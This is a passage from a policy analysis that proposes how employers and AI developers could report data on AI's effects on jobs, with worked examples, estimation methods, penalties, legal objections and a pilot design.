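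New questions won't help much if fewer people answer them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report to the Appropriations Committees* (2026) outlines a plan to modernise the monthly household survey, after senators raised concerns about falling response rates. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) says that even determining who is unemployed is surprisingly difficult. Measuring the small part of unemployment that AI may have caused will be harder still.

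### What workers, unions and whistleblowers can add

Workers often know whether an AI system does what their employer claims, as the dispute at Commonwealth Bank of Australia showed. An assurance provider that checked only the layoff list would have missed the union's evidence about call volumes, but it might have found that evidence by interviewing staff.

Unions have their own interests. A union trying to stop job cuts may argue that AI doesn't work, while one campaigning for new laws may blame AI for cuts that had other causes. Their evidence is most useful when others can check it, as they can with call volumes or overtime records. In the United States, only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, so most employers don't face this kind of scrutiny.

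European workers have stronger rights to information. EU law requires employers planning collective redundancies to give workers' representatives the reasons in writing, along with the number and types of workers affected. The representatives can then challenge the employer's explanation before the layoffs happen. In New York, nobody is required to question an employer that leaves the box on the state's form empty.

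Germany's Works Constitution Act goes further by requiring employers to tell works councils, which employees elect to represent them, about plans to use AI. Employers must also discuss staffing plans with the council, so it may learn about vacancies the company intends to leave unfilled. If the council has to assess an AI system, it can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. But many German workplaces have no works council, and council members must keep business secrets confidential, so the public may learn little of what they know.

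Individual workers take a bigger risk when they speak up. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of how often and why US workers fail to report work-related injuries and illnesses. An injured worker can at least claim compensation, but someone who suspects that AI was the real reason for a colleague's layoff usually gains nothing by reporting it.

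Whistleblowers can gain more if a company has misled investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An engineer who knew people were doing work that the company credited to AI would have a strong reason to come forward. The programme doesn't cover a false layoff notice unless the company also broke securities law.

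A whistleblower could supply the internal memo that outsiders would need to prove an employer had hidden AI's role in layoffs. The memo might show that managers approved 120 layoffs because they expected an AI system to take over the workers' calls. That would be good evidence that the employer's stated reason was false, but the managers could still have been wrong about how many people the system would replace.

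## A reporting system for AI's effects on jobs

Employers can only guess how many people they would have employed without AI. A better reporting system would therefore ask them only for facts they can record, and independent researchers would estimate how much of the change in jobs AI caused.

Researchers and officials have called for parts of such a system. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, urged senators in July 2026 to set standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). *Position* (2026) recommends tracking tasks, AI use and companies' deployment decisions over many years. It also recommends combining surveys, job postings, usage statistics and administrative records, because each source is flawed and researchers can check one against another.

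### The employer's form

Employers with at least 250 staff, averaged over three years, would file the form every quarter. The averaging stops a company from escaping the rules as soon as it cuts jobs. For each site and occupation, the form would ask for:

- headcount in the pay period that includes the 12th of each month, and how many of those employees are under 25
- hires, layoffs and other departures
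- posts the employer closed or left empty for more than 90 days, and approved vacancies it cancelled
- paid hours
- contractors' jobs, or spending on contractors if the contract doesn't specify a number of jobs

US employers already give state unemployment insurance offices a headcount for the same pay period, so officials could automatically compare the two figures. Monthly reporting dates would also make it pointless to postpone a layoff by a few days.

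The employer would then list each AI system that takes over or speeds up a task. For each system, it would give the task, the sites, the dates when managers approved it and when staff or customers began using it, and one measure of workload, such as the number of calls. Large employers could probably keep these records. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, already advises its members to tag layoffs, hiring freezes and cuts in hours by their relationship to AI.

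The employer would enter its own estimate of how much AI had changed its headcount in a separate box, labelled as an estimate, along with its method and the headcount it would have expected without AI. It could write "no estimate" unless it had given investors, staff or the press a number. If it had, it would have to enter the same number, which would make it harder to give different audiences different accounts.

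Over the year, the hypothetical bank's forms for its three call centres would add up to this, assuming that 200 of its call handlers were under 25 at the start and 95 at the end:

| | Call handlers | AI support staff |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount at start of year | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hires | 0 | 30 |
| Layoffs | 120 | 0 |
| Other departures | 150 | 0 |
| Headcount at end of year | 730 | 30 |
| Under 25, start and end | 200 and 95 | 0 and 0 |
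| Posts closed or left empty | 150 | 0 |
| Average paid hours a week, start and end | 40 and 40 | none and 40 |
| Contractor jobs ended | 60 | 0 |

The bank would list one AI system, which was approved in November and has answered routine calls at all three sites since 1 March. In the same entry, it would report that calls fell 10% over the year. In the attribution box, the bank might put −140 employees, assuming that without the system, staff numbers would have fallen in proportion to calls.

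If the bank had to file a layoff notice, the notice would cover only the 120 layoffs. The form also covers the 150 posts the bank didn't refill and the 60 contractor jobs. It shows that the number of call handlers under 25 fell by more than half, while the number of older ones fell by about a fifth. It also shows that the bank assumed none of the fall in calls was due to AI.

### How researchers would estimate AI's effect

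A researcher with forms from many employers could compare sites that introduced an AI system with similar sites that didn't. The usual method is called difference-in-differences. If A is average headcount at the sites that adopted AI and C is average headcount at the comparison sites, then:

effect = (A after − A before) − (C after − C before)

Suppose 50 call centres introduced AI for routine calls and their average headcount fell from 300 to 240 in a year. At similar centres without it, the average fell from 300 to 285. The estimate is:

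(240 − 300) − (285 − 300) = −60 + 15 = −45

The adopting centres lost 60 jobs each on average, but they would probably have lost 15 anyway. AI therefore accounts for 45 of the lost jobs per centre, or 15% of the original staff.

The result is an average, so it can be used to check employers' estimates as a group, but not one bank's figure of −140. If the 50 centres' own estimates of AI's effect averaged only −20, employers would be understating it by more than half.

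The estimate is right only if the adopting centres would have followed the same trend as the others without AI, and they may not have. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the jobs most exposed to AI were already deteriorating before the technology spread. Liya Palagashvili of Mercatus told senators that some of the slowdown in hiring young workers may have begun before the main generative AI models came out, Roll Call reports. If the adopting centres had already been losing 20 more jobs a year than the others, the effect of AI would be nearer −25 than −45. Researchers can check for this by running the same calculation on the years before deployment, when the result should be close to zero if the trends were the same.

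The Foundation for American Innovation points out that companies may also adopt AI while they are expanding, restructuring or changing their business model. If a centre closed its evening shift in the month its AI system started, the formula would count those job losses as caused by AI too. Comparing call handlers with other staff at the same company would help, since a general cost-cutting drive would probably affect both.

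Some employers stop hiring before the system arrives. If the adopting centres had each left 20 vacancies unfilled while they waited, their "before" headcount would already be 20 too low, and the estimate would miss those jobs. The form therefore includes the date managers approved the system, so researchers could start the comparison from then.

AI can also affect the comparison centres. Suppose 10 of the 15 jobs they lost disappeared because customers moved to the banks with faster AI service. Without AI, headcount at a typical centre would have fallen by only 5, so the effect at the adopting centres would be −55. As more employers adopt AI, unaffected comparison sites will become harder to find. Recording deployments by task would delay this problem, because a centre that uses AI for emails but not for calls could still serve as a comparison for calls.

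### What AI developers would publish

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the difficulty of linking usage data to employment, wages or hiring as one of the main gaps in the evidence. The proposed system would give developers four duties to help close this gap.

Developers would publish usage statistics for every product, including those they sell to businesses, on two fixed dates a year. A fixed schedule would stop a developer from holding back figures until it had good news to publish alongside them.

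Companies would register each study of AI and jobs before analysing the data, stating the question, the sample and the main measure. Within a year they would publish the results or explain why they hadn't. Outsiders would then have a list of unfinished and abandoned studies, which they lacked in the dispute over OpenAI's economic research.

Developers would keep their categories stable and, after any change, publish figures under both the old and new categories for a year. Suppose a developer reports that 40% of use was automated in June and 52% in December, but it relabelled its data in between. If the old labels would have given 43% in December, only 3 of the 12 percentage points reflect a change in how people use AI.

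Developers would also give outside researchers secure access to the data. Social Science One's *How will individuals' privacy be protected when companies share data?* describes one way to do this, in which researchers write their code using an artificial dataset and then submit it to run on the real one. An independent committee would choose the projects. The developer would have 30 days to check the output for private information, but couldn't block a conclusion.

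Access is more restricted now. OpenAI (2026) offers selected outside economists a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for research help, and approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. It promises them independence in design and analysis, but requires them to share interim findings and coordinate publication through an agreed OpenAI review. The review is meant to protect accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A privacy check is reasonable, but a company could use a review of context to soften an unwelcome result.

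OpenAI also rules out sharing conversations under any circumstances, so outsiders couldn't check how accurately its models had labelled them. To allow such checks, developers could ask some users to let approved researchers read their conversations, although the users who agreed might not be typical.

A bill in Congress would standardise usage data but leave participation voluntary. Under the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), the Labor Department would set common task categories, and developers could submit data by category, place and age group. The first submission would cover the previous two years. The public database would combine all the developers' figures, so readers couldn't tell which developer's product people were using for which tasks. It would also exclude anything a developer's customer contracts keep confidential, which might remove much of the business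 use that matters most for jobs.

The bill would also forbid federal agencies from drawing an adverse inference from a developer's silence. Unravelling depends on that inference, so the bill would give a developer with unwelcome data even less reason to publish it. If Congress made the duties compulsory, the Federal Trade Commission might enforce them. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure that would have the commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

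Someone would also have to combine the developers' and employers' data. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that the Labor Department's AI Workforce Research Hub could set common standards for usage data and arrange partnerships with payroll companies and large employers. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, would require the department to set up such a hub.

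### Checks and penalties

Officials would compare every form with the employer's unemployment insurance filings, then send checkers to a random sample of employers. The state would assign the checkers and pay them from a central pool, as in the Gujarat experiment. Other checkers would repeat some visits. For three years, no checker could sell other services to an employer they had visited.

Checkers would start from the payroll list of everyone who left. They would also ask staff which software they use and search invoices for AI systems missing from the form.

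The right fine depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an employer would gain $200,000 by hiding layoffs, checkers visit 5% of employers a year, and a visit uncovers the error 95% of the time. Hiding the layoffs stops paying only if the fine is above:

$200,000 / (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ $4.2 million

If automatic matching caught half of such errors before any visit, a fine of about $380,000 would be enough. Under New York's AI Labor Information Act, an employer that filed nothing for a whole year would owe at most $182,500.

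An employer would be fined for factual statements it knew or should have known were false, but not for an honest mistake it corrected promptly. It also would not be fined for an attribution that researchers disputed, as long as it had followed the method it described, because the risk of such fines would lead every employer to write "no estimate".

Staff representatives at each site would receive the site's form two weeks before filing and could attach comments, for example if they had evidence like the union's at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Staff could also report errors confidentially to the state, and an employer that punished them for doing so would have to reinstate and compensate them. The New York bill has no such protection, although the state's general whistleblower law might cover some cases.

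The evidence for the parts of this design is uneven:

| Part | Closest test elsewhere | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed figures and dates | UK pay gaps, US greenhouse gases | Whether detailed staffing figures would be as reliable |
| Random, centrally paid checks | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Whether they work on payroll records at large companies |
| Matching with official records | Workplace injury reports | How many mismatches would be honest errors |
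| Registered study plans | Clinical trials | Whether developers would follow them |
| List of AI systems with dates | None | Whether employers can date a gradual rollout |
| Separate attribution box | None | Whether it would make public claims more careful |
| Staff comments | One dispute at an Australian bank | Whether non-union staff would speak up |

The list of AI systems is the weakest point, because the researchers' comparison depends on it. A bank can say when an AI system started answering calls, but a law firm whose staff gradually began using a chatbot for research may not have a meaningful start date to report.

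### Objections

The Business Council of New York State, which has more than 3,200 members, says that New York's bill would impose a severe administrative burden. Its main complaint is that separating AI from other causes is "statistically speculative". This complaint has little force against a form on which companies mostly report recorded facts.

The form would still cost firms money, and small firms would pay more per employee. Suppose it took a firm with 60 employees 40 hours a year and a bank with 20,000 employees 2,000 hours. At $50 an hour, that comes to $33 per employee for the small firm and $5 for the bank. Converting job titles into official occupation codes would be among the harder tasks, though the Foundation for American Innovation thinks AI could help. A threshold of 250 employees spares small firms the expense. A sample survey could cover them instead, though less precisely.

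The Business Council also fears that competitors could learn about members' technology, even from combined figures. This can happen when only two banks in a region report, because each can subtract its own figures from the total to get the other's. The state should therefore publish nothing for groups of fewer than three employers, and share the list of AI systems only with approved researchers. Companies' total headcounts, hires, layoffs and unfilled posts would be public. A competitor could learn from them that a bank was shrinking its call centres, but not which calls its AI system handled well.

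Small numbers can also expose individuals. If a site has two payroll clerks and reports one departure for "other" reasons, colleagues will know who that was. Public tables would have to leave out small groups, and sometimes a second group too, so that nobody could work out the missing number by subtracting the other groups from the total.

US law on compelled speech is a more serious obstacle. Under the First Amendment, the government has more freedom to make companies disclose plain facts than contested opinions. In its 1985 *Zauderer* decision, the Supreme Court allowed a rule that required "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising. In 2015, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down a requirement that companies say when their products had not been found free of minerals that finance conflict in central Africa. A company could argue that having to say AI caused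 140 job losses is closer to the conflict minerals case. Headcounts are closer to the plain facts covered by *Zauderer*, and a confidential list of software doesn't force a company to say anything in public.

Constitutional concerns already affect AI bills in New York. In November 2026 Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She wrote that its "one-size-fits-all approach" might raise constitutional problems. Trade groups representing companies including OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. The bill covered artistic and expressive content, which a staffing form would not.

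A state law might also conflict with federal policy. The Business Council expects Congress to override New York's bill, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Law360. A state could collect headcounts, hires and hours as ordinary labour statistics without mentioning AI, but the list of AI systems would be more open to challenge.

Employers could also avoid the AI label by calling a system "workflow software". The form's definition covers any AI system that takes over or speeds up a task, but some employers would still mislabel theirs. Suppose a fifth of the comparison call centres secretly used AI and lost an average of 45 jobs to it, the same as the centres that reported using AI. The comparison group's average would fall by an extra 9 jobs, and the estimated effect would shrink from −45 to −36. Hidden AI use therefore makes the estimate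 too small, but it doesn't distort the headcounts.

Companies would be much more tempted to hide AI's role if their answers could lead to a tax. Senator Michelle Hinchey's first version of the New York bill, introduced in 2025, would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. She dropped the tax because supporters couldn't clearly say where the money would go, according to the National Law Review. Leaving it out also gives companies less reason to misreport, so legislators who want such a tax should base it on something other than this form.

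Better official records might provide most of the needed information at lower cost. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding occupation, hours and work location to the quarterly wage records that nearly all employers already file. By comparison, only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the JOLTS survey each month. The foundation says its proposal would be less of a burden than expanding JOLTS or making companies disclose AI's effects. The Mercatus Center testimony also argues that modest investments could give federal agencies a timely system for measuring AI's effects. Some states have already added job titles, hours or locations to their wage records, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth.

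This objection is largely right. A state with better wage records could fill in the headcounts, hires and hours itself, and ask employers only for the rest. But wage records don't show unfilled posts, contractors' jobs, why someone left or when an employer started using an AI system. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes matching the records with measures of AI use by occupation, but those measures don't show which employers use AI.

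The choice also depends on what lawmakers want the data for. Wage records and a confidential survey may be enough to track national trends. Lawmakers need company reports if they also want workers and investors to be able to check what a particular employer says about AI and jobs. The AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters, which have backed New York's bill, mainly want regular data that would help the state plan retraining and protect workers, according to the New York State Senate.

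### A pilot that could show the design fails

New York could test the form without further legislation if Hochul signs the AI Labor Information Act. The State Senate's text of the bill requires the labour department to design the reporting forms and lets it add requirements related to hiring. The Business Council calls this power a "blank check", so employers might challenge a much longer form in court. Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide, and the CHRO Association considers a veto plausible. She might instead sign the bill on condition that the legislature delays the first deadline, March 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026). A delay would leave time to pilot the form.

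The state could randomly divide 900 employers with at least 250 staff into three groups of 300 for two years. All would add occupations to their wage records, and then:

- one group would file the full form and face random checks
- one would file only the three estimates in the New York bill
- one would answer a short confidential survey about its use of AI

Suppose 100 employers in the full-form group introduced AI for an important task and 200 didn't. If employers' yearly changes in headcount typically vary by 15 percentage points (one standard deviation), the margin of error on the estimated effect would be:

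1.96 × 15 × √(1/100 + 1/200) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

The pilot could therefore detect a fall of 8%, roughly what Hosseini and Lichtinger found for junior staff at companies adopting AI. It would probably miss a cut of 0.7%, the average that executives expected over three years. Narrowing the margin to 0.7 points would take about 8,000 employers.

The state should publish its tests for failure before the pilot begins. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but these would be reasonable:

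- Checkers find that more than a tenth of full forms misstate layoffs or unfilled posts by over 5%.
- Checkers find unlisted AI systems at more than a fifth of the sites they visit.
- Researchers still find a clear "effect" when they pretend that each AI system started two years earlier.
- Wage records and the short survey give estimates as precise as those from the full form.

If the form failed either of the first two tests, the state could try clearer definitions or more frequent checks. If it failed the third, the comparison sites would be too different for researchers to attribute the job losses to AI. If the short survey did as well as the form, the state should drop the list of AI systems, spend the money on wage records, and require only the public staffing figures.
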